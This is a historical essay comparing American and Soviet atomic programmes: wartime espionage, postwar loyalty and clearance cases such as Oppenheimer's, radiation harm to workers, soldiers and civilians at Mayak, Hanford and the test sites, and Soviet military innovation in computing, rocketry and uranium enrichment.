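Wartime agents handled more than 1,000 investigations of suspected subversion and over 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), by the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the leaks came from carelessness. About a hundred cases involved espionage.

Even a spy the agents had identified could escape punishment. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe how the FBI and the Army identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, and watched the Soviet officer who ran him, but Hiskey "got away with it". Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass attracted no suspicion during the war. The Nuclear Museum reports that the Army drafted George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained, and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944. Yet the Army claimed in its secret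 history that prompt action had stopped any substantial information from getting out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Atom bomb espionage*.

More surveillance of the same kind would probably not have caught the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Agents concentrated on people with visible communist ties and on careless talk. Fuchs arrived with the British team, so the Americans relied on British vetting, and Hall was a teenage prodigy from Harvard. The restrictions at Los Alamos may still have discouraged other spies.

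### Clearance and loyalty after 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was to see Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Commission then decided whether to grant clearance. Civil servants also had to pass a separate loyalty test. Wulf, who was a security officer at the commission, traces that test through two presidential orders in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (1976).

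Truman's order of March 1947 let the government dismiss or refuse to hire anyone if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the person was disloyal. Evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any group on the attorney general's list of subversive organizations. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty.

President Dwight Eisenhower's order of April 1953 went further and required each appointment to be "clearly consistent" with national security. Officials could also count heavy drinking, mental illness or "sexual perversion", their term for homosexuality, against an employee. From that October they could also count a refusal to answer a congressional committee on grounds of self-incrimination.

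If the FBI's report raised doubts about someone who needed clearance for atomic work, a local board heard the case and advised the local manager. After an adverse recommendation, the person could appeal to a review board in Washington. The commission's general manager normally made the final decision. Job applicants gained these rights only in September 1950. The accused had no general right to question the informants until after the Supreme Court ruled against a similar system for defence contractors in 1959.

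The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) told Congress that the government had investigated about 200,000 people between January 1947 and the end of 1950. Of the some 2,300 people whose cases went to further review, about 700 received clearance and the other 1,600 resigned, left or were refused. So at most 0.8 per cent of those investigated lost their place in the programme because of doubts about them.

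Under the 1947 order, which covered the whole civil service, investigators referred 26,236 people to loyalty boards by 1953. The government removed or refused 560 of them on loyalty grounds, and another 6,828 withdrew their applications. Some presumably gave up out of fear or weariness, while others found different jobs. Between 2 and 28 per cent of the people referred therefore lost or missed out on a federal job because of the order, leaving aside 569 cases that went to the Army.

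Formal refusals understate the harm in the weapons programme too. One contractor at the Pacific test sites recorded 22 formal denials of clearance, but it had dropped another 367 men earlier because of unfavourable information. The number of refusals also leaves out scientists who never applied, and nobody counted them.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him 24 allegations. All but one concerned his left-wing associations and what he had said about them, and the other concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* describes how he could have resigned quietly as a consultant but asked for a hearing.

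A board of three, chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president, heard Oppenheimer's case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not cleared to see. The FBI had also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what it learned about his talks with his lawyers. Under questioning, Oppenheimer admitted that part of what he had told Pash in 1943 was a "cock-and-bull story". Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands.

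The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The dissenter, Ward Evans, was its only scientist. Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, also recommended against him. The commissioners voted four to one to refuse clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) published its reasons on 29 June. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, and did not rely on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth, who had written the Smyth Report, dissented.

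Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the day after the commission's ruling. Joseph Campbell, who voted with the majority, noted in his opinion that the commission had used Oppenheimer's services only three times in two years. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that another commissioner, Eugene Zuckert, would not let the contract lapse without a ruling because Oppenheimer's clearance let him read Los Alamos reports and advise other scientists.

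Oppenheimer lost his access to secret work, but kept his liberty and his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In July the Federation of American Scientists openly sent the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, proposals for fairer procedures. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

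### Condon, Qian and the Rosenbergs

Condon became director of the National Bureau of Standards after the war and campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy. In March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The historian Jessica Wang shows that the case against him was thin. The committee quoted an FBI letter saying that Condon had met an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that their contacts were related to spying.

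Scientific societies defended Condon in public, two government bodies cleared him and Truman greeted him on stage at a scientific meeting. The committee's chairman later went to prison for padding his payroll. But Condon's opponents could keep reopening the case. In 1954 the Navy cleared him for a project at his new employer, Corning Glass, but withdrew the clearance four months later after a newspaper reported it, and Condon gave up seeking clearance. New York University withdrew an offer amid rumours that hiring him would cost it federal money, and he found a permanent university post only in 1956.

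Qian Xuesen was a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 he lost his security clearance over alleged Communist Party membership in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to return to China, immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years because of his technical knowledge. He left for China in September 1955, after talks that also freed Americans held there, and later led its missile programme.

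The punishments for atomic spies bore little relation to the damage each had done. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg received the harshest penalty. A jury convicted them in 1951 of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953 after two years of appeals. Soviet telegrams decoded by American codebreakers confirm that Julius was a spy. The case against Ethel was much weaker, and her brother Greenglass later admitted giving false testimony against her. Fuchs, who had given Moscow far more, served nine years in a British prison. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because they could not reveal the decoded telegrams in court.

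### Effects on weapons work

The Oppenheimer hearing could not have delayed the first American hydrogen bombs, because the Ivy Mike and Castle Bravo tests came before it. There is also little sign that clearance rules left the laboratories short of staff, since few of the people investigated lost their jobs.

The effect on candour is harder to judge. The commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash effort on the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, more than two years after the first loyalty order, so that order had not silenced them. After 1954 every adviser knew that unpopular advice could appear in a list of charges, even if the final ruling set it aside. Some probably became more careful. The University of North Carolina Press page for Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* describes scientists' resistance and "ultimate accommodation to the state". This is evidence that scientists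 changed their political behaviour, but not that they gave worse technical advice.

The clearest harm was the loss of talented individuals. Besides Qian, the country lost David Bohm, a theorist from the Berkeley group. He refused to answer the House committee's questions, and Princeton let his contract lapse even though a court acquitted him of contempt of Congress. He moved to Brazil in 1951. Lomanitz was also acquitted, but after losing his teaching job he had to work as a labourer. Waldinger's finding that losing star scientists does lasting damage suggests that the small number of dismissals may understate the harm. But Qian worked on rockets and Bohm on basic theory, so losing them did little to slow the bomb programme.

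### A difference of degree or of kind

The table compares what usually happened to scientists under suspicion while the two countries were building their first atomic and hydrogen bombs. It leaves out people convicted of spying.

| Test | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Loss of clearance or job, sometimes a blacklist | Loss of post, house arrest or prison |
| Appeal | Boards and courts, with limited rights | A letter to Stalin or help from a patron |
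| Publicity | Newspapers and scientific societies could take up a case | None without official approval |
| Exit | Usually possible within the country, but officials could refuse a passport | Risky, and almost never possible abroad |

Some writers think Soviet and American practices differed mainly in degree. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* (1999) calls the Oppenheimer hearing a "humiliating show trial". Both governments used informers, judged people by their friends and ruined careers without proving a crime. According to the Nuclear Museum, about a tenth of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearance by 1950, so the pressure reached many people who never faced a hearing.

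The argument that American loyalty tests differed in kind from Soviet coercion rests on the options suspects still had. Condon had allies in Congress and found other employers, and Bohm won in court. In a Soviet show trial, the authorities decided the outcome in advance and the defendant could expect prison or death. Oppenheimer's hearing was unfair, but one board member and one commissioner voted for him and went on with their lives. No American bomb scientist went to prison for a technical failure or for criticizing the programme.

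The second view fits the evidence on penalties and appeals better, while the first is closer to the truth about surveillance. The difference was also smaller for people with few connections or without citizenship. Lomanitz had no hearing before the Army drafted him, and the United States kept Qian from leaving for five years despite ordering him to go.

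## Comparing radiation harm to workers, soldiers and civilians

Loyalty boards and police files mostly affected educated staff. Radiation harmed many more people in both countries, including miners, conscripts and farmers who did not know what the nearest plant was making. To compare that harm, we need to know how many people each programme exposed, how large their doses were and how many fell ill as a result.

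### Measuring dose and risk

One gray (Gy) is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) adjusts this for the type of radiation, because alpha particles from plutonium do about 20 times as much damage per joule as gamma rays. For gamma rays, the two units are equal. Older records use rads and rems. *Beyond Chernobyl*, a short report on Russian nuclear accidents, converts these at 100 rads to the gray and 100 rems to the sievert.

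Most people receive 2 or 3 millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. A whole-body dose of 4 or 5 gray within a few hours kills about half of people who aren't treated. The same dose spread over years is much less likely to kill quickly but raises the risk of cancer. Uranium miners' exposure is usually measured in working level months (WLM). One WLM is roughly a month's work in air with a standard concentration of the decay products of radon, a radioactive gas.

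Researchers usually express the added risk of death as β in this equation:

death rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × dose)

*Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) estimates that each gray of radiation raised the death rate from solid cancers among workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex, by 12 per cent of the rate for similar people with no dose. The estimate excludes cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects. Workers hired between 1948 and 1953 received 0.69 gray on average, which would raise their death rate from the remaining solid cancers by about 8 per cent.

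Such estimates come from cohort studies, which follow a group of people for decades and compare those with high and low doses. Russian and American scientists worked together on the Mayak studies from the 1990s. The American Department of Energy ended its support after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the last joint results stop at 2015 for the workers and 2016 for people living nearby (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*). These results appear in *30 Years of International Collaboration on Cancer Risk Estimation* (Sokolnikov and Preston, 2024) and *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston, 2024).

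The epidemiologist Steve Wing studied workers at Hanford, the American plutonium site. Laurier (2024) compared uranium miners hired from 1960 onwards, and Roscoe and colleagues (1995) studied Navajo miners. Boice and colleagues (2022) traced American servicemen who took part in nuclear tests. Among civilians, the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study examined people who had lived near the site as children. Bauer and colleagues (2005) studied villagers near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Kerber and colleagues (1993) studied schoolchildren downwind of the Nevada test site. Doctors from Brookhaven National Laboratory examined the people of Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands, for decades.

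| Group | People | Dose | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak workers | 25,757 | Mean 354 mGy | 930 lung cancer deaths by 2015; risk rises with plutonium dose | Sokolnikov and Preston |
| Hanford workers | 26,389 | Mean about 20 mSv | Lung cancer deaths rise with dose received after age 55 | Wing |
| Villagers on the Techa River | 28,111 | Mean 41 mGy | Solid cancer deaths up about 6 per cent per 100 mGy | Preston |
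| Villagers exposed by the 1957 explosion | 18,241 | Mean 10 mGy | Same estimate, from the combined group | Preston |
| Children near Hanford | 3,440 | Mean 174 mGy to the thyroid | No rise in thyroid disease with dose | Hanford Thyroid Disease Study |
| Soldiers at Totskoye | About 45,000 | Uncertain | No comparable study | None |
| American test veterans | 114,270 | Mean about 6 mSv | No link between dose and leukaemia | Boice and colleagues |
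| Semipalatinsk villagers | 19,545, half in a comparison group | 20 mSv to about 4 Sv | Solid cancer deaths rise with dose | Bauer and colleagues |
| Schoolchildren downwind of Nevada | 2,473 | Mean 170 mGy to the thyroid in Utah | Thyroid tumours rise with dose | Kerber and colleagues |
| Rongelap islanders | 64 | Over 1.5 Gy | Burns, then many thyroid tumours | Brookhaven |
| East German miners hired from 1960 | 25,067 | Typically 18 WLM | 470 lung cancer deaths | Laurier |
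| New Mexico miners hired from 1960 | 2,537 | Typically 39 WLM | 94 lung cancer deaths | Laurier |
| Navajo miners | 757 | Often hundreds of WLM | Lung cancer deaths 3.3 times the expected number | Roscoe and colleagues |

The Hanford dose is the average for workers at Hanford, three other American weapons sites and a naval shipyard. Thyroid doses are not comparable with the whole-body doses in the other rows, because radioactive iodine concentrates in that small gland.

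### Plutonium workers at Mayak and Hanford

The average Mayak worker received about 18 times as much external radiation as the average American worker, although the two countries' official limits were almost the same. The Manhattan Project allowed 0.1 roentgen a day, or about 1 mSv. Soviet rules of 1948 allowed 1 mSv per six-hour shift, about 300 mSv a year. According to Norway's radiation authority, DSA (2008), the average dose at the Mayak reactor in 1949 was 936 mSv, three times the limit. At the plant that separated plutonium from the spent uranium, the average stayed above 700 mSv a year until 1953.

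Between 6 and 28 per cent of the workers hired from 1948 to 1958, depending on the plant, developed chronic radiation sickness, a disorder of the blood and nerves that follows months or years of high doses. *Mortality among workers with chronic radiation sickness* reports no cases among people hired later. Forty-three workers had acute radiation sickness after accidents, according to the 2026 study *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*.

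Plutonium inside the body did further damage. Preston (2024), in *Effects of Occupational Exposures on Cancer Mortality in the Mayak Worker Cohort*, reports 0.67 liver cancer deaths per 10,000 person-years among workers with no plutonium dose and 820 among those with more than 10 gray to the liver, though the higher rate rests on only five deaths. Georgetown Lombardi's *Rate of Rare Liver Cancer High Among Russian Nuclear Workers, Particularly Women* (2025) reports raised rates of two types of liver cancer. At Los Alamos, by contrast, *Mortality among workers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2021) found little evidence that radiation increased lung cancer, though it linked plutonium to bone cancer.

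Radiation also harmed American workers. In a combined study of American, British and French nuclear workers, Daniels estimates that the death rate from solid cancers rises by 52 per cent per gray, or about 1 per cent at 20 mSv. The harm per gray seems no smaller than at Mayak, so the much greater harm at Mayak came from larger doses.

### Repairing the first reactor by hand

The first production reactor at Mayak held its uranium in aluminium tubes, which corroded and let water leak into the graphite. On 20 January 1949 the managers shut the reactor down to replace the tubes. The safest way to empty it was to drop the uranium slugs through the bottom into a pool of water. But this would have damaged many of the slugs, and the project did not have enough fresh uranium for a second load.

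Workers instead pulled about 39,000 radioactive slugs out through the top, into the hall where they were standing, and sorted the sound ones from the damaged ones. Most of the plant's male staff took turns. Kurchatov helped with the sorting, and Efim Slavsky, a senior manager, later said that Kurchatov would have died if he had stayed to the end. The reactor restarted on 26 March.

The average of 936 mSv for 1949 covers the whole year, not just these nine weeks, so it does not show exactly how much of the dose came from the repair. Waiting for new uranium would have avoided most of the handling but further delayed a bomb that was already late, so the repair is good evidence that the deadline harmed people.

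But over 30 per cent of the workers received more than 1 Sv a year in 1950 and 1951, after the successful test, so the deadline for the first bomb cannot explain those doses. By then the government was in a hurry to build a stockpile, and it still let managers ignore the limit.

The Americans faced a similar choice in March 1946, when radiation was making the graphite swell in Hanford's first reactor. They shut the reactor down to preserve it. By then they had two more reactors, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*, and the war was over, so the shutdown set their programme back much less than it would have set back Kurchatov's in 1949.

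### The Techa River, the 1957 explosion and Hanford's iodine

Mayak released 2.75 million curies of waste into the Techa River, 95 per cent of it between March 1950 and November 1951. The curie measures the amount of radioactive material, not the dose people receive. Villagers downstream drank the river water and cooked with it, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. Strontium from the waste settled in their bones and irradiated the marrow, where leukaemia starts.

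Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2008) attributed 31 of 49 leukaemia deaths on the river to radiation, excluding one type that radiation is not thought to cause. Krestinina (2024), in *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure*, reports 86 such deaths in the larger group that includes people exposed in 1957. The estimated risk per gray has fallen to about a third of the earlier figure. At the average marrow dose of 278 mGy, the new estimate implies that radiation caused about 38 per cent of the 86 deaths, or 33, which is a much smaller share than before but nearly the same number. A similar calculation suggests that radiation caused about 80 of the group's 3,783 deaths from solid cancer.

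On 29 September 1957 a cooling system at Mayak failed, and a tank of waste dried out, overheated and exploded. This is usually called the Kyshtym accident, after a nearby town. Of the 20 million curies in the tank, 2 million drifted beyond the site. Officials moved 1,100 people from the three nearest villages within two weeks, but another 2,280 left only after about eight months and 8,300 more after 11 to 22 months. Soviet specialists led by Buldakov estimated that the worst-affected villagers received an average of 0.52 Sv before they left. A later study attributed 26 cancer deaths over 50 years to the accident.

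Preston counts 1,598 people who belonged to both groups. Their average dose was 271 mGy, more than six times that of people exposed only on the Techa.

Hanford's neighbours breathed in radioactive iodine or drank it in milk. The plant released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1972, most of it in 1945. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so letting used fuel cool before dissolving it allows most of the iodine-131 to decay. In 1945 the engineers shortened the cooling to get plutonium sooner.

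In the Green Run of December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 to help the Americans practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. They dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still contained a quarter of its iodine-131. After 90 days, less than a two-thousandth would have remained. Nobody warned the people living nearby. But the Green Run made up only about 1 per cent of Hanford's iodine releases, and ordinary production in 1945 exposed people to much more iodine.

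The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study found no link between radiation dose and thyroid disease. This does not rule out a small effect, because the scientists had to estimate doses from people's memories of how much milk they drank as children, and errors in those estimates could have hidden it.

### Soldiers and people near test sites

On 14 September 1954 the Soviet air force dropped a bomb of about 40 kilotons near Totskoye, in the southern Urals, and some 45,000 troops carried out a mock battle around the blast area. The soldiers had to keep the exercise secret for decades. The bomb exploded high enough to limit local fallout, but without a proper study nobody can say how many soldiers it harmed.

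The American army held its Desert Rock exercises in Nevada between 1951 and 1957. Tens of thousands of troops watched nuclear explosions, some from trenches a few kilometres away, and many then advanced towards the blast site. The average dose was low, but an early study of 3,224 men at one 1957 test, Smoky, found nine cases of leukaemia when about 3.5 would be expected. The larger study by Boice and colleagues found no link between dose and leukaemia, so the Smoky cases may have been due to chance or to conditions at that test. These American exercises were also coercive, because conscripts in both armies had to obey orders.

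The first Soviet test in 1949 exposed more than 25,000 people downwind, whom the government had not evacuated. Bauer and colleagues found a β of 1.77 per sievert for solid cancers in the Semipalatinsk region. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality*, a 2026 study, describes this result as consistent with its own. But when Bauer and colleagues left out the comparison villages, β fell to 0.81, so some of the apparent effect may come from other differences between villages. In 1957 the authorities opened a clinic to study the exposed people and called it a brucellosis dispensary, after a disease of livestock.

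For Nevada, the same 2026 study gives an average external dose of only about 0.5 mGy. Doses were larger close to the site, and the average excludes radioactive iodine in milk, which gave some children high thyroid doses. Families near the Trinity test of 1945 received no warning.

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 exposed the people of Rongelap to radiation doses far above those of almost any civilian in Nevada. The Americans evacuated them two days later, after fallout had burned their skin, and returned them in 1957 to a still contaminated island. The islanders left again in 1985, with help from Greenpeace. They lived under American administration but could not vote in American elections, so the usual protections of a democracy did little for them.

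### Uranium miners

Doctors knew before the war that miners in the Erzgebirge often died of lung cancer. The Soviet-run Wismut company nevertheless sent tens of thousands of men into those mines, many of them at first against their will, and ventilation remained poor until the mid-1950s. By the end of 1998 about 2,400 of the 59,000 men in the main Wismut cohort had died of lung cancer.

American miners were free to leave, though many Navajo families had few other sources of income. The Public Health Service began studying uranium miners in 1950, but it agreed with the mining companies not to alarm the men about the danger. The federal government did not set strict limits on radon until around 1970. White miners in the main Colorado Plateau study were exposed to an average of about 580 WLM, roughly twice the Wismut figure. Among men hired from 1960, 1.9 per cent of the East Germans and 3.7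 per cent of the New Mexicans had died of lung cancer by the end of the studies. Differences in age and smoking may explain part of this gap, but the mining figures are not evidence that the United States protected its miners better.

### Kate Brown's two plutonium cities

The historian Kate Brown argues in *Plutopia* (2013) that the plutonium cities of Richland, beside Hanford, and Ozyorsk, beside Mayak, were much alike. Both gave selected families good housing, schools and shops. In return, Brown writes, residents gave up civil rights and control over their bodies, and trusted managers who hid the dangers. Both plants left much of the dirtiest work to people who could not live in these cities, such as prisoners and soldiers in the Urals and temporary labourers at Hanford. Brown estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades.

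Brown makes a strong case about concealment. The American government did not publish the main records of Hanford's releases until 1986, and Moscow did not admit the 1957 explosion until 1989. Her comparison of curies is less convincing. Hanford released about 110 million curies into the Columbia, but the river is huge and most of the material decayed within days. The official study estimated a dose of roughly 15 mSv for people who ate a lot of fish from the river. Mayak released much less into the Techa but did more harm.

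Brown's use of residents' memories has also drawn criticism, because a sick person's testimony cannot show that radiation caused the illness. She can reasonably answer that the official evidence has gaps too. Only 7,059 of the 25,757 Mayak workers had been monitored for plutonium, and Sokolnikov and colleagues had lost track of almost 23 per cent of the group by 2008. These gaps make the risk estimates less certain, but they are too small to account for an 18-fold difference in workers' doses.

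### Warnings, courts and compensation

Hanford workers who distrusted the plant could resign, but Mayak's staff could not leave for other work to limit their radiation dose. Villagers on the Techa did not know they were in danger, and the authorities evacuated several thousand of them without saying why.

American courts helped victims less than we might expect. In 1984 a federal judge ruled for ten people who had sued over fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the government could not be sued over its policy choices. Navajo miners lost a similar case, and soldiers could not sue the government at all over injuries from their service. Lawsuits against Hanford's contractors took more than twenty years.

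Newspaper reports naming patients whom government doctors had injected with plutonium led President Bill Clinton to appoint the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994. The committee's 1995 report covered almost 4,000 experiments, including 18 plutonium injections, as well as the Green Run. It concluded that the government should have warned the uranium miners. The Soviet Union held no comparable public inquiry.

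Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, which included an apology. The act paid people with certain diseases $50,000 if they had lived downwind of the Nevada test site, up to $75,000 if they had taken part in nuclear tests, and $100,000 if they had mined uranium. It lapsed in June 2024. A law of 4 July 2025 revived it, raised the first two payments to $100,000, and moved the employment cutoff for uranium workers from the end of 1971 to the end of 1990. It also added people exposed to the Trinity test in New Mexico and people who had lived near nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims are open until the end of 2027. The act still does not cover people who lived downwind of Hanford.

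In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia passed a law to compensate victims of the Techa dumping and the 1957 explosion. Both countries paid late, but Americans could campaign for payment decades before Soviet victims.

### Haste, secrecy and coercion

Haste explains some of the harm on both sides. It led Hanford to dissolve fuel too early in 1945 and Mayak to salvage its uranium by hand in 1949. But Hanford's builders were at least as rushed as Mayak's, and doses to Hanford's workers stayed low. DuPont had designed the plant so that operators could handle the most dangerous material by remote control, from behind thick concrete.

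Secrecy caused harm in both countries because people could not avoid a danger they did not know about. They included villagers along the Techa River, people who drank milk produced near Hanford, and Oak Ridge staff whom nobody had told how uranium behaves in water. The Green Run and the delayed evacuations of 1957 depended on secrecy, but they did not require a secret police force.

Coercion is the most likely explanation for one part of the Soviet record, the years when Mayak's managers kept trained staff working at doses far above the legal limit. Staff who were free to quit could have pressed managers to reduce the doses. Poor equipment and inexperience also raised the doses, and the study data cannot separate their effects from those of coercion. Average lifetime doses fell from 690 mGy for people hired in 1948–53 to 349 mGy for those hired in the next five years, but Stalin's death and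 better equipment came at about the same time.

The figures also leave out the people the state coerced most. The Mayak study drew its subjects from the plant's personnel records, so it presumably excludes most of the prisoners and conscripts who built the complex. About 70,000 inmates from 12 labour camps reportedly worked there, and no study has followed them.

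## Catching up and leading in Soviet military science after the bomb

Soviet military science is often said to have been good at reproducing known weapons and poor at opening new fields. RDS-1, the first Soviet bomb, is not enough on its own to test this claim, because it was an unusual project whose designers had an American model to follow. The claim can be tested against the next forty years of Soviet work on computers, rockets, fusion and uranium enrichment, which was sometimes behind that of other countries and sometimes ahead.

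### What managers know at the start

Managers of catch-up work know more beforehand than managers of frontier work about whether the goal is feasible, which route leads to it, and what would count as success. Beria's managers knew all three for RDS-1. Sakharov's group did not know whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible or which route to take, but a test explosion would show whether a design worked. Some research has no such test, because nobody can say in advance which result will matter.

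People who accept the common verdict attribute it to how the Soviet system worked. A ministry can check a copy against the original, so it can set deadlines and reward people for meeting them. Priority over civilian users is most useful when managers already know what they need. Gannes (1985), in *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, quotes a British specialist's estimate that at least 60 per cent of qualified Soviet scientists and engineers worked in defence. American scientists and engineers spent perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of their time on defence.

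The same system gave people little reason to try something new. A factory manager who tested an unproven method could miss his production target and lose his bonus, and he gained little if the method worked. Secret laboratories shared few results with open ones, so civilian industry learned little from military research and had little to offer in return. Gannes notes that in America, chip technology that Honeywell had developed for the military turned up in car ignition systems.

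An American with a rejected idea could try another armed service, a foundation or a private investor. Soviet scientists could get money only from the state, but the state usually kept at least two design bureaus in each major field of weapons, so an inventor could sometimes find a second patron.

### Evangelista on who starts a new weapon

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American innovation comes from below. Researchers in a company or government laboratory propose a weapon, win over their colleagues and promote it to officers and officials. They then wait for an event, often a foreign threat, that gives political leaders a reason to approve it.

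By his account, innovation in the Soviet Union comes from the top. Early proposals from scientists usually get nowhere, though institutes may do some cheap preparatory work. When a foreign advance alarms the leadership, it orders a response and mobilizes industry.

The atomic bomb fits this model well. Soviet leaders ignored the Kharkov physicists' 1940 proposal and ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. But American leaders also reacted to foreign advances. Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet test, and Congress created NASA, the American space agency, after the first Soviet satellite. If the model is right, the Soviets should rarely have been first, so the cases in which they were first are its most useful test.

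### Computers and the IBM 360

Soviet engineers had built their own computers since 1950, but machines by different designers usually could not run each other's programs. In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a range of small and large machines that all ran the same software. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the first System/360 machines, which appeared in 1965, showed that such a range was practical. The Soviets now had a goal they knew could be achieved, as they had after Hiroshima.

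Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, trace the Soviet response through declassified documents. In 1967 the leadership accepted its experts' view that earlier measures to speed up computer production had failed and that the gap was still growing. The government considered proposals from several ministries and chose to copy the American machines, ignoring the alternatives leading scientists had suggested. Bodrova and Kalinov blame departments that pursued their own narrow interests and leaders who did not see how important computers were.

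Moscow announced its new Ryad range of computers in 1967, but the CIA thought the final decision to follow IBM came only in 1969. Production began in 1972, seven years after the first IBM 360s, when IBM was already selling their successor. Time reported that the fastest Ryad design would perform 1.5 million operations a second, compared with up to 12 million for the American Cyber 76.

Alexandrov, a physicist from the bomb programme who was president of the Academy of Sciences by 1985, told *Izvestia* that "blind copying" of foreign ideas often causes a country to fall behind. He may have been right about the later years, but copying IBM cannot have started the Soviet lag in computing, which was already growing while the Soviets used their own designs.

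Capitalist companies copied IBM too. RCA in America, Siemens in West Germany and later Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan sold machines largely compatible with IBM's, and by about 1980 the Japanese hardware was as good as the original. These companies could buy the best components on the world market and lost customers if their machines were slow or unreliable, whereas Ryad's makers had a guaranteed buyer and could not legally import much of the equipment they needed.

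### The moon rocket that failed four times

The Soviet leadership ordered a moon landing in 1964, three years after President John F. Kennedy set the same goal for the United States. Evangelista describes this kind of delayed response. The rocket for the landing, the N1, flew four times without a crew and failed each time.

The first N1 failed 68.7 seconds into its flight on 21 February 1969, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The second, on 3 July, fell back and destroyed its launch pad, 17 days before Americans walked on the moon. The Worlds of David Darling's *N-1* attributes the second failure to debris that an engine sucked in from the oxygen tank. The engine's pump exploded, starting a series of failures that wrecked several neighbouring engines. The flights of 27 June 1971 and 23 November 1972 lasted 51 and 107 seconds. The government cancelled the programme in May 1974, with a fifth rocket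 nearly complete.

The Soviets had not mastered very large engines or the burning of liquid hydrogen, as Smithsonian Magazine explains, so they put 30 smaller engines on the first stage of the N1, compared with five on the American Saturn V. If each engine works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five work in 95 per cent of flights (0.99⁵), but all 30 work in only 74 per cent (0.99³⁰). The N1 could fly with a few engines shut down, but its engine failures were not independent, because one exploding engine could damage the next.

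The Soviets never ran a ground test of the whole first stage, which might have exposed such faults. The individual engines were very good, and an American company later bought dozens of the leftovers. The N1 therefore failed mainly because of a late start, too little money and poor testing of the complete system, and its failure is weak evidence that Soviet engineers lacked new ideas.

### The first intercontinental missile and Sputnik

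On 21 August 1957, after two failed flights earlier that year, the Soviet R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. The American Atlas did so 15 months later. On 4 October 1957 an R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The same design later launched the first lunar probes and the first man in orbit, as Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* recounts.

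The Soviets had begun by copying the German V-2 rocket, but they had no foreign design to copy for the R-7. Sputnik does not fit Evangelista's model well either. The initiative came largely from Sergei Korolev, the R-7's chief designer, who proposed a satellite in 1954. The government approved it in January 1956, after the United States had announced plans for its own satellite. The American plan helped, but no country had yet launched one.

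The R-7 was so powerful partly because its designers expected it to carry a hydrogen bomb weighing several tons. American warheads were much lighter for their explosive force, so American missiles could be smaller. The R-7's size and power made it a better space launcher but a worse weapon. It took hours to prepare for launch, and the Soviets built only a handful of pads for it.

### The gas centrifuge, the tokamak and the layered bomb

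Groves had shut down wartime work on centrifuges because, as the National Security Archive notes, the machines kept breaking down. The Soviets also switched to other methods but continued centrifuge research on a small scale. Ord thinks both countries had committed too early to one basic design and then only adjusted the details. The changes that finally made centrifuges practical used existing engineering techniques.

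Fritz Lange, one of the Kharkov physicists behind the 1940 bomb proposal, had started Soviet research on centrifuges in the 1930s. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, dates the breakthrough to early 1952. The new machine had a short rotor that spun on a thin needle, and a magnetic bearing held it steady at the top. In October 1955 the government ordered a pilot plant with 2,435 centrifuges. A large plant in the Urals opened in stages between 1962 and 1964. By the early 1990s centrifuges had completely replaced diffusion. This cut the electricity used for enrichment by about 90% and doubled or tripled capacity.

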